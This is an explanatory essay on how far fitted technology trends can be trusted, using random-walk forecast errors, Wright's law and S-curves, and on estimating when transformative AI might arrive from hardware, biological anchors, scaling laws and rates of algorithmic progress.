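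The table shows how much depends on budgets if compute per dollar keeps growing 1.4-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in the largest training budget | Growth in compute | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold, as in recent years | 4.9-fold | 4.3 years |
| 1.7-fold, like total capital spending | 2.4-fold | 8 years |
| None | 1.4-fold | 21 years |

The middle row is the most plausible for the years after 2027, because its growth rate is close to the current growth rate of the world's supply of AI chips. At that rate, training compute would double about every ten months, still much faster than Moore's law.

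## How far ahead can a fitted trend be trusted?

A fitted trend can be trusted for about ten years if the forecast gives a wide range and the measure isn't close to a limit. Forecasts like those for training compute extend an average growth rate, but growth varies from year to year, and the effects of that variation build up. For a measure that doubles every two years with fairly ordinary variation, the 95% margin of error in either direction is a factor of five to eight after ten years and 30 to 100 after thirty. These margins assume that the trend continues, but a physical limit can end it with little warning in the data.

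### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The shocks have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *K*. The same model works for a measure that grows, such as transistors per chip. Doubling every two years corresponds to a drift of ln 2 / 2, or 0.347. If *K* is 0.2, annual growth is typically 41% and falls between 16% and 73% in about two years out of three.

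An ordinary fitted line treats each year's deviation as temporary, so a measure that has fallen below the line should return to it. In a random walk, a bad year lowers every later value as well. The forecast therefore starts from the latest value and adds the average yearly change of the past *m* years, once for each year ahead. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the error in a forecast *t* years ahead is

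error variance = *K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The *K*²*t* part comes from future shocks. Each shock has variance *K*², and the variances of independent shocks add up. This part would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

The *K*²*t*²/*m* part comes from estimating the drift. An average of *m* yearly changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*. A forecast *t* years ahead multiplies any error in that average by *t*, and so multiplies the variance by *t*². The two parts are equal when *t* = *m*. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the growth rate adds more to the forecast's variance than future shocks do.

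Suppose a measure has doubled every two years for 20 years, with *K* = 0.2. Ten years ahead, the central forecast is a 32-fold rise. The error variance is 0.04 × (10 + 100/20), or 0.6, which gives a standard deviation of 0.77. A rough 95% range is 1.96 standard deviations either way, or a factor of about 4.6, so the forecast is a rise of between 7-fold and 150-fold. The trend line takes nearly nine years to climb from the lower value to the higher one.

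Real shocks aren't independent, because good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a share *θ* of each year's shock carry over into the next. The error variance becomes

*K*² × [(1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²)(*t* + *t*²/*m*) − 2*θ*] / (1 + *θ*²)

They found that *θ* = 0.63 matched the errors of real forecasts best. In the example, this value raises the variance by 80% and widens the range to between 4-fold and about 250-fold. The table extends the example to other horizons.

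| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7-fold | 2 to 15 | 1.6 to 20 |
| 10 | 32-fold | 7 to 150 | 4 to 250 |
| 20 | 1,024-fold | 86 to 12,000 | 36 to 29,000 |
| 30 | 32,768-fold | 1,100 to 980,000 | 330 to 3.3 million |

The value of 0.2 for *K* is slightly optimistic for computing. Farmer and Lafond estimated 0.24 for the cost of a transistor, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM. Across all the technologies they studied, those that improved faster tended to have larger shocks. Their fitted line gives a *K* of about 0.28 for a technology that doubles every two years.

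DRAM shows how wide a realistic forecast range can be. Its price fell by about 36% a year over 37 years of data. The central forecast is that a dollar will buy about 90 times as much memory in ten years, with a 95% range of 6 to 1,300 times even if the shocks are independent. At the recent rate of decline, 19% a year, a dollar would buy about 8 times as much after a decade. That is just inside the range, so under this model one of the best-known slowdowns in computing could be chance variation around the old trend.

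### Testing forecasts on the past

A hindcast is a forecast that uses only the data available at some past date, so the researcher can compare it with what happened next. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. For each of the remaining 53, they took every run of six consecutive years, estimated the drift and *K* from its five yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. That gave 6,391 forecasts, though many overlap. They divided each error by the size the model predicted, so they could compare errors across technologies as different as beer and DNA sequencing.

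The errors grew with the forecast horizon almost exactly as the model predicts when it assumes correlated shocks. When it assumes independent shocks, the predicted squared errors were only about half the real ones. The match is partly due to Farmer and Lafond choosing *θ* to fit these errors, but that choice did not guarantee that a single value would work at nearly every horizon from one to 20 years, as it did. Longer histories also improved the forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes, beyond which too few of the series had enough data.

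Costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than had been forecast many years ahead. This bias was not statistically clear in forecasts of up to 11 years, and few of the series were long enough to test it beyond that.

These results support the error formula, but few of them are about computing. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are electronic hardware (transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes). Dropping 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, also made the test easier. A forecaster at the time could not have known which costs would stop falling.

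According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, Zhang and colleagues later fitted Moore's law directly to the transistor counts of CPUs from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the counts up to 2018. All the later processors fell within the predicted range. Four years is too short for a demanding test, though. If the doubling time had lengthened from two years to three in 2014, the trend value for 2018 would have been only 37% lower, and individual processors differ from one another by far more than that.

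### Wright's law

An exponential trend depends only on time, as if progress would arrive whatever companies did. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule for aircraft, that cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production is the number of units ever made. Wright's law is

cost = *B* × (cumulative production)^(−*w*)

*B* and *w* are constants for each technology. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn from making things.

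In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six laws for forecasting the cost of a technology. They used data on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of cost and production figures. For each past date, they fitted every law to the data before it and forecast the costs after it. Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production, gave the best forecasts, with exponential trends close behind. A law based on yearly production did worse at short horizons. Another, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison.

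The choice of law mattered much less than the choice of technology. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

The hindcasts also applied Wright's law to the true production figures for later years, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Someone who uses the law to forecast costs in 2036 must first forecast production up to 2036, and that extra uncertainty could easily erase the law's narrow lead.

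The two laws perform alike because Wright's law also makes cost fall exponentially when cumulative production grows exponentially, as the engineer Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls by 10.6% every year, and both laws fit a chart of cost against time equally well. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology they studied.

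Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison on 51 products with the random-walk method and again found similar performance. They also worked out that Wright's law should do better only when production growth fluctuates, because under steady growth the effect of learning can't be told apart from the effect of time. If the standard deviation of yearly production growth equals its average, the *t*²/*m* part of the error variance halves. For a ten-year forecast from 20 years of data, that narrows the margin of error by only about 9% on the logarithmic scale.

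The laws give very different forecasts when a market stops growing. If yearly output levels off in the example above, cumulative production rises about fourfold over the next ten years instead of 32-fold. Wright's law then predicts that the cost will fall by 36%, whereas the exponential trend still predicts a 67% fall.

This difference matters for computing, where sales and performance have grown together for decades. But we can't tell from past data whether production lowers costs, because lower prices also raise sales. Lafond and colleagues cite studies on each side, including one that found technologies improving quickly before anyone sold them.

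### Has growth been faster than exponential?

If the growth rate keeps rising, a straight line on a logarithmic scale will underestimate future values. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested this on six long series. Three measured information storage, transmission and processing, and the other three measured the same things per dollar. Five of the six went back to the nineteenth century.

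The researchers fitted a family of curves that includes the exponential as a special case. In the faster-growing curves, the doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount each year until it reaches zero, when performance would become infinite. These faster-than-exponential curves fitted all six series significantly better than an exponential did. Since nothing physical can become infinite, they concluded that such growth would have to break down at some point.

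They also tried Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and a curve that joins two ordinary exponentials with different rates at a break. The two-part curve scored best on five of the six series after a penalty for its extra parameters, but the differences were too small to choose between the curves.

Nordhaus found a single large break in the 1940s, when electronic computers replaced mechanical ones. That one jump in the growth rate is enough to rule out a constant exponential over 100 years, but it doesn't imply that growth was still accelerating at the end of that period.

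The data have other weaknesses. The series contain only record-setting devices, with long gaps between some of them, and they combine technologies as different as punched cards and optical disks. They come from a collection published in 2006, so they stop before disk prices levelled off and only shortly after clock speeds did. Nagy and colleagues warned that their curves describe the past and may not predict the future. The later slowdowns in DRAM, disks and single-thread performance make continued acceleration look very unlikely for hardware in general.

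### Why early data hide the limit

*Growth Models*, a section of a forecasting textbook, treats Moore's law as unusual because it lasted so long. More often, a technology follows an S-curve, which starts almost exponentially and flattens near a limit. The standard form is the logistic curve. For a measure that starts at 1 and has a limit *L*, its value after *t* years is

*L* / (1 + (*L* − 1)e^(−*rt*))

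where *r* is the initial growth rate, or ln 2 / 2 for a measure that at first doubles every two years. The table compares an exponential with two logistic curves that start at the same rate.

| Years | Exponential | Logistic, limit 1,000 | Logistic, limit 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 16 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

After ten years, two limits that differ tenfold have produced almost the same value. No realistic set of measurements could tell them apart.

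The curve with the lower limit stays hard to tell from the exponential for much longer. After 16 years it is 20% below the exponential, about the size of one ordinary yearly shock if *K* is 0.2. After 20 years it has reached half its limit and is 51% below. But in a random walk, 20 years of shocks typically add up to a deviation of 59% downwards or 144% upwards, so chance could still explain the gap.

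A forecaster therefore has to learn about a limit from something other than the trend. For some measures in computing, the limit can be calculated. No signal can cross the Atlantic faster than light travels in a vacuum, and a number format can't have fewer than one bit. Where no such calculation exists, a long straight line on a chart gives little information about how close the limit is.

Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, offer a method for forecasting technologies that follow S-curves. They forecast with 90% confidence that solar panels will supply between 18,000 and 290,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050. The top of that range is 16 times the bottom, even though the method has been validated and assumes the shape of the curve.

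### Successive S-curves

A sequence of S-curves can look like one long exponential. If each technology improves a measure 32-fold before it levels off, and a successor takes over every ten years, the measure doubles every two years on average over many decades, although no single technology keeps up that pace. A talk printed in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) described this pattern as a "cascade of S-curves" and called the resulting trends remarkably predictable.

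Computing per dollar kept rising as computers moved from mechanical parts to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits. Companies have a strong incentive to look for a successor when the current technology slows down.

But the exponential trend lasts only if each successor arrives on time and brings a large enough gain. If each technology in the example takes 15 years to replace instead of ten, the doubling time rises from two years to three. If a successor arrives on time but offers only an eightfold gain, the doubling time for that decade is 3.3 years. Each past succession depended on a separate invention, so past successions don't show that the next technology exists.

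A successor may also keep one measure growing but not another. When clock speeds levelled off, manufacturers turned to more cores, which kept total throughput rising but did not make a single core faster. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, recommends treating S-curves as patterns in data, without assuming that they explain what causes growth. The same caution applies to a chain of S-curves, because anyone can draw one under a past exponential, and doing so is no evidence that another S-curve will follow.

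### Choices that change the forecast

The error formula assumes that the forecaster chose the measure and the period before seeing the results. But people usually choose them afterwards, which adds errors the formula leaves out.

How far a fitted trend can be trusted depends most on which measure it tracks. Around 2003, clock speed, single-thread performance and transistor counts had all grown rapidly for decades, and any of them could have served as "computing power". Over the next 15 years, the fastest desktop clock speed rose 1.6-fold and single-thread performance about ninefold. Transistor counts would have risen 180-fold at their old pace of doubling every two years. A forecast of continued growth would look right today for transistor counts but badly wrong for clock speed, though the evidence for the two was much the same in 2003.

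The start date of the fit can matter almost as much. Nordhaus estimates that computing per dollar grew 24% a year from 1975 to 1985 and 110% a year from 1985 to 1995. In 1995, a trend fitted from 1985 would have predicted a 1,700-fold gain over the following decade, while a trend fitted from 1975 would have predicted only a 120-fold gain. Nordhaus's estimate for the next period was 84% a year, which gives an actual gain of about 450-fold over the decade. Nothing in the data available in 1995 showed which forecast to favour.

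Tests for structural breaks can reduce this freedom. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then two lines that meet at a break, and checks whether the two lines fit better by more than chance would explain. If the analyst searches for the break date that gives the best fit, the test has to be stricter, because some date will always look like a break. The value that the test statistic must exceed at the usual 5% level then roughly doubles. Nagy and colleagues (2011) quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". They let the data choose the break but seem to have used the ordinary test, so their results are probably somewhat less certain than they appear.

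Even a good test takes time to detect a slowdown. Suppose a measure has doubled every two years for 20 years, with *K* = 0.2 and independent shocks, and then starts doubling every four years. By a rough calculation, an analyst who knows when the change happened needs about seven more years of data to have an even chance of confirming it, while one who has to search for the date needs more than 25. A complete stop takes only three or four years to confirm, even with a search. This helps explain why nobody disputes the break in clock speeds, while researchers still disagree about whether transistor counts have slowed.

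Studying only the trends that lasted makes exponential growth look more reliable than it is. Suppose 24 measures are all growing exponentially, and each has an even chance of slowing down in any decade. After 30 years, about three will still be on their old trends. Someone who studies only those three will see 30 years of unbroken growth and may take it for a law, but each still has an even chance of slowing down in the next decade.

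Moore's law is famous partly because it lasted, so its long record makes such trends look more reliable than they generally are. A fairer test would list every measure that looked exponential at some past date and count how many continued. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts come fairly close, since they include many unremarkable technologies, but they omit 13 of the kind that such a list would need.

### Extrapolation against expert judgement

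Despite these problems, simple extrapolation has often been more accurate than expert forecasts. Farmer and Lafond note that experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the US were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Experts may share mistaken information, follow one another or have an interest in the outcome. A fitted trend doesn't have these biases, although the person who chooses the trend may.

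In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues made the most direct comparison, between experts' forecasts for six energy technologies and forecasts from exponential trends and Wright's law. The models did better overall, but *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* reports that every method tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

Some expert forecasts fail because experts try to predict the wrong kind of event. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judged MIT Technology Review's predictions of breakthrough technologies to be poor, and suggested that rates of improvement in existing technologies would be a better guide. The suggestion is reasonable, but one magazine's poor record doesn't show how well forecasts based on those rates would have done.

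Extrapolation can also be less accurate than expert forecasts. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar energy kept growing at its historical rate, it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels produced 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar power supplied about 7% of electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The extrapolation was far too fast, although the agency's scenario will probably prove too slow. Farmer and Lafond had tested their method on costs, but this was a forecast of how much people would build.

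Clock speed is the clearest case in computing where expertise helped. The industry's 2001 roadmap forecast a speed for 2016 that was about seven times too high, but extending the growth of 1985 to 2002 would have given one about 35 times too high. The random-walk model with *K* = 0.2 and correlated shocks would also have failed, because the low end of its 95% range for 2016 would have been about 11 GHz, well above the actual 4.2 GHz.

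Farmer and Lafond recommend using both trends and expert opinion. The clock-speed case suggests how to combine them. A trend gives a better starting estimate than most people's intuition, and its past errors give a minimum width for the forecast range. The forecaster should then calculate how much power, material and money the trend would require by the end of the period. For both clock speeds and the 2018 trend in training compute, that calculation would have revealed the problem years before a statistical test could.

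## Can hardware trends date the arrival of transformative AI?

Hardware trends can show roughly when a given amount of computing will become affordable, but nobody knows how much is needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Plausible estimates differ by a factor of a million or more. Computing takes about 40 years to grow a millionfold if it doubles every two years, and less than nine years if it grows fivefold a year, as training compute has recently done.

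The argument for dating AI from hardware has three premises:

1. AI of a given ability needs a certain amount of computing.
2. A trend shows when that amount will become affordable.
3. The software will be ready by then.

If all three are true, the remaining time is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the doubling time.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, which scientists understand better than most nerve tissue. By his account, the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes 100 trillion (10¹⁴)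 instructions a second.

The result depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina. By the counts in the same paper, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would give one trillion instructions a second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that his estimate had been one trillion in the 1970s and ten trillion in the mid-1980s. It reached 100 trillion when he switched from neuron counts to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

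Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chess chips did the work of about three trillion ordinary instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate. The two figures agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec found that plausible but had no separate measurement of it, so the check gives little support to his estimate.

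Moravec predicted that a $1,000 machine would be powerful enough to match the human brain in the 2020s. He estimated that this would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. A cheap computer in the late 1990s performed about 500 million, so it was 17.6 doublings short. By his account, computing power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Counting from 1998, those rates give arrival dates of 2033, 2024 and 2016 respectively.

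Moravec expected AI to arrive only once computers were cheap, because he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. Companies have since spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run, because they can copy the finished model for any number of users. Moravec had predicted that large computers would learn from big training sets and pass the results to many smaller robots, but he didn't conclude that this would justify spending far more on the large computers.

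Moravec also allowed time for software. In *Rise of the Robots*, a magazine article from about 1999, he expected machines with this much power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about 20 years after the hardware became cheap.

### Kurzweil's estimate and the hardware of 2026

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used a more cautious figure of 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 100 times Moravec's. He assumed that computing per dollar was doubling about every year and that the doubling time would keep shrinking, so a $1,000 computer would reach that speed around 2020. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a machine that could pass for a human in conversation by 2029.

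After inflation, $1,000 in 1998 is worth about $2,000 today, and $1,000 in 2005 about $1,700. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card launched in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, is therefore a fair comparison. However, shops have often charged more, and the buyer still needs a computer to put it in. The table compares the card's peak speeds, and the speed of a 16-core desktop processor, with the two requirements. The processor's speed is calculated on the assumption that each core completes four instructions per cycle at 5 GHz.

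| Kind of computing | Operations a second | Compared with Moravec's 10¹⁴ | Compared with Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions on a desktop processor | about 3 × 10¹¹ | about 300 times too slow | about 30,000 times too slow |
| 32-bit arithmetic on the GPU | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ | fast enough | 95 times too slow |
| 4-bit arithmetic on the GPU | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 17 times as fast | 6 times too slow |

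Moravec's forecast for speed was close to correct if GPU arithmetic counts, and GPU arithmetic probably should count, since image processing suits GPUs well. Kurzweil's forecast has failed even if we count arithmetic in the shortest number format. If computing per dollar keeps growing 30% a year, 32-bit arithmetic will reach his target in the early-to-mid 2040s.

Moravec's forecast for memory was much less accurate. He estimated that the brain stores about 100 trillion bytes, one for each synapse (a connection between neurons), and he thought computers had always come with about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of his estimate for the brain. At $3 a gigabyte, a low price by 2026 standards, 100 trillion bytes of DRAM would cost $300,000.

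### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when a cheap computer could run a program as capable as the brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. She compared the training compute needed with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that her framework treats compute as a key bottleneck, so forecasters can track a measurable quantity instead of AI progress itself.

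One anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. Another is all the computing done by nervous systems over the course of evolution. The anchors with the most influence on her result describe a neural network of about the brain's size, and multiply three quantities:

training compute = operations per second × training examples × seconds per example

Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The seconds per example, which she called the effective horizon length, depend on how long the model must act before it gets useful feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run research projects might have to finish a project first.

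If the model needs 20 trillion examples, training takes 2 × 10²⁸ operations at one second per example, 7 × 10³¹ at one hour, and 6 × 10³⁵ at one year. The horizon length alone can therefore change the requirement by a factor of 30 million, and we cannot tell from brain anatomy which length is right.

Cotra weighted each anchor and combined them into a probability distribution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a blogger's review of the forecast, puts the gap between GPT-3's 10²³ operations and transformative AI at about twelve factors of ten. The typical requirement is therefore near 10³⁵ operations with the algorithms of 2020.

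Ajeya Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and that this number would double every two and a half years. She also expected budgets to grow and algorithms to improve. Overall, she estimated a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2050.

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%. She had previously pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. The main reason for her update was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon produce such a model. Coding and machine-learning experiments also give quick feedback, so she gave more weight to short horizons.

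She also found that her starting figure for hardware was nearly ten times too low. An error of that size equals eight years of growth on the hardware trend alone. In her full model, where budgets also grow and algorithms improve, it equals less than two years of growth at the rates she expected for the early 2020s.

Her original hardware assumptions imply 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2025, and the corrected starting point implies nearly 4 × 10¹⁸. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4, released that year, work out to about 10¹⁸, which is between the two. Prices in 2026 vary widely. A company that rented H200s from Amazon at $5 an hour and used them at 40% of peak speed got about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, less than her original assumptions imply. A company that bought a B200 for $40,000 and ran it at 40% of peak speed for four years would get about 2.6 × 10¹⁸, counting only the cost of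 the chip and its electricity.

### Is there a fixed amount of computing that AI needs?

The anchor based on a human lifetime has already been tested. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second does about 10²⁴ in 30 years. GPT-4 probably took about 20 times that much compute to train and did not transform society, so a lifetime's worth of compute wasn't enough with the methods of 2023. Cotra had expected this and gave the anchor little weight.

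Running a model seems to take less computing than estimates based on the brain suggest. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra still puts a child's brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and guesses that a frontier model uses about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 100 tokens a second, the model would use 4 × 10¹³ operations a second, one twenty-fifth of the brain's rate. Yet Anthropic's Fable model finished the video game Pokémon FireRed in June after about 50 hours of play, which she considers close to a ten-year-old's pace.

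By these estimates, current AI takes far more computing to train than a person's brain uses while growing up, and probably less to run than a brain does. A game is a narrow test, and the brain figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. But if AI needs far more computing than a brain to learn and less to act, a single brain-equivalent number can't describe how much computing it needs.

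The requirement also depends on what people count as transformative, as Cotra's revision shows. Her median date for transformative AI moved by ten years between 2020 and 2022, although her estimate of the brain's computation did not change.

### Converting uncertainty into years

If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a requirement that is uncertain by a factor of *F* makes the date uncertain by

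ln *F* / ln *g* years

A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, or 40 years if each doubling takes two years. The middle column of the table uses 2.4-fold growth, the most plausible rate for training compute after 2027.

| Uncertainty in the requirement | Doubling every two years | 2.4-fold a year | Fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 6.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000-fold | 20 years | 7.9 years | 4.3 years |
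| 1,000,000-fold | 40 years | 16 years | 8.6 years |

The same disagreement about how much computing power is required therefore shifts the forecast date much more when growth is slower. Kurzweil's requirement was 100 times Moravec's. That difference delays the forecast date by less than seven years if computing per dollar doubles every year, as Kurzweil assumed, but by nearly 18 years if it grows 30% a year.

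Fast growth narrows the range of dates only if it lasts until compute has passed the highest plausible requirement. Suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁷ operations today, and transformative AI needs somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³⁴. If compute grows fivefold a year, it passes the low end in 1.4 years and the high end in ten. If growth slows to 2.4-fold a year after the first two years, compute takes nearly 17 years to pass the high end. If budgets instead stop rising after those two years, and only cheaper hardware adds compute, at 1.4-fold a year, it takes about 40 years.

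Compute reaches the low end of the range on the same date in all three cases, because it gets there before growth slows. A forecaster who expects fast growth to end soon should therefore give the next few years a fairly high probability and spread the rest over several decades. If the requirement is equally likely to fall within any of twelve orders of magnitude, fivefold annual growth covers about 6% of that range each year, while 1.4-fold growth covers only 1.2%.

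Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the method in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but thought the anchors could still set limits on when transformative AI might arrive. Using them this way is more defensible than using them to produce a single median date. But the limits are narrow enough to be useful only while compute is growing quickly, and even then they depend on having the right set of anchors.

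### Diminishing returns in scaling laws

Scaling laws offer a way to study the value of compute without comparing AI to brains. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to the compute used to train it. For language models, the error is usually the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a law known as Chinchilla, after a model they trained. If a developer divides compute well between a larger model and more data, their formula becomes

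loss = 1.69 + *c* × compute^(−0.154)

where *c* is a constant. No model can get below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss halves each time compute rises about 90-fold.

As a model improves, equal reductions in loss require larger increases in compute. Lowering the avoidable part of the loss from 0.4 to 0.3 takes 6.5 times as much compute. Lowering it to 0.2 takes another 14-fold increase, and to 0.1 another 90-fold. The avoidable loss falls by 22% a year if compute grows fivefold a year, but by only 5% if compute grows 1.4-fold.

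In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an earlier law with no floor and an exponent of about 0.05. Under that law, halving the whole loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute, which is probably the source of Ord's million-fold figure. The two laws describe similar data over the range they were fitted to, but give very different results when extrapolated far beyond it.

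The older work and Chinchilla also disagree about data. Cotra's forecast relied on the older work, in which a model 1,000 times as large needs about 250 times as much data. Under Chinchilla it needs 1,000 times as much, so training it takes about four times as much compute as the older work implied. A commenter on her 2022 update worried that text would run out first, citing an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text. That estimate was too low, since Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens two years later, but larger models still need more data as well as more compute.

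Scaling laws alone can't determine how much compute transformative AI would require, because nobody knows what loss a transformative model would have. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, such as its loss, from its capabilities, the practical problems it can solve. A capability may appear suddenly even though performance improves smoothly with compute. A forecaster who knew exactly how far loss would fall by 2030 would still have to guess what a model with that loss could do.

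### How fast do algorithms improve?

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Better algorithms reduce that amount, while better hardware and larger budgets increase the compute available. Forecasters therefore often multiply the growth rates and call the result growth in effective compute.

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra chose a slower rate, about 1.3-fold a year, because researchers can work directly towards a simple benchmark but not towards a transformative model. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any other.

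Later estimates of algorithmic progress were higher. Pilz and colleagues report a study of image classifiers up to 2022 in which the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold improvement each year. The cost of training a classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. If hardware became four times as cheap in that time, algorithms must have contributed about a 50-fold gain, or 2.7-fold a year, which is close to the study's estimate. Early work on language models found a gain of about threefold a year.

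In December 2025 Anson Ho, who also led the study of CMOS limits, and colleagues estimated the rate at about sixfold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that has long warned about advanced AI, estimated 16- to 60-fold a year for what it called catch-up progress. Over five years, threefold annual improvement cuts the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 243, sixfold by about 7,800, and 60-fold by nearly 800 million.

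Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. A developer who is catching up can train on text generated by that model and already knows which methods work, whereas the developer of the best model has no better model to learn from. Multiplying a 60-fold catch-up rate by the growth of the largest training runs would therefore greatly overstate progress at the frontier.

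The measured rate of progress also depends on the test. Studies of next-token prediction miss most of the gains from post-training, which makes a model more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Benchmark scores include those gains, but they also rise when developers train specifically for the benchmark. Scores on an old, easy test may improve slowly because researchers have already found the best shortcuts, which is Astral Codex Ten's explanation for the AlexNet study's low rate.

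Some algorithms also save more compute in large models than in small ones, so a rate measured on small training runs may not apply to large ones. *GATE* lists this among its limitations because it represents all algorithmic progress with a single number. Finally, developers usually change the algorithm, data and compute together, and the best developers rarely disclose how much compute they used. This makes it hard to separate their effects and helps explain a range as wide as 1 to 50.

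Effective compute grows fivefold a year at the bottom of that range, where better algorithms add nothing to the growth in training compute, and 250-fold a year at the top. A thousandfold shortfall would therefore take between 15 months and just over four years to close, even if the requirement and the hardware trend were both known exactly.

### What went wrong with Cotra's forecast

The analyst John Crox compared the growth rates assumed in Cotra's forecast, and in a later version by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms improved about threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold, and this gap accounts for roughly three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from training runs getting longer, which Cotra had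 left out.

Davidson's version, which allows AI to speed up its own development, had given 2043 but gives 2030 with Epoch AI's figures. Many forecasters now expect a date close to 2030, which Astral Codex Ten treats as evidence that the method was sound and one input was wrong. This is weak evidence, because transformative AI hasn't arrived and the forecasters could be wrong too. The corrected model's threefold annual rate of algorithmic improvement is also only one value from a wide range. At 50-fold a year, effective compute would have crossed Cotra's twelve factors of ten by about 2025.

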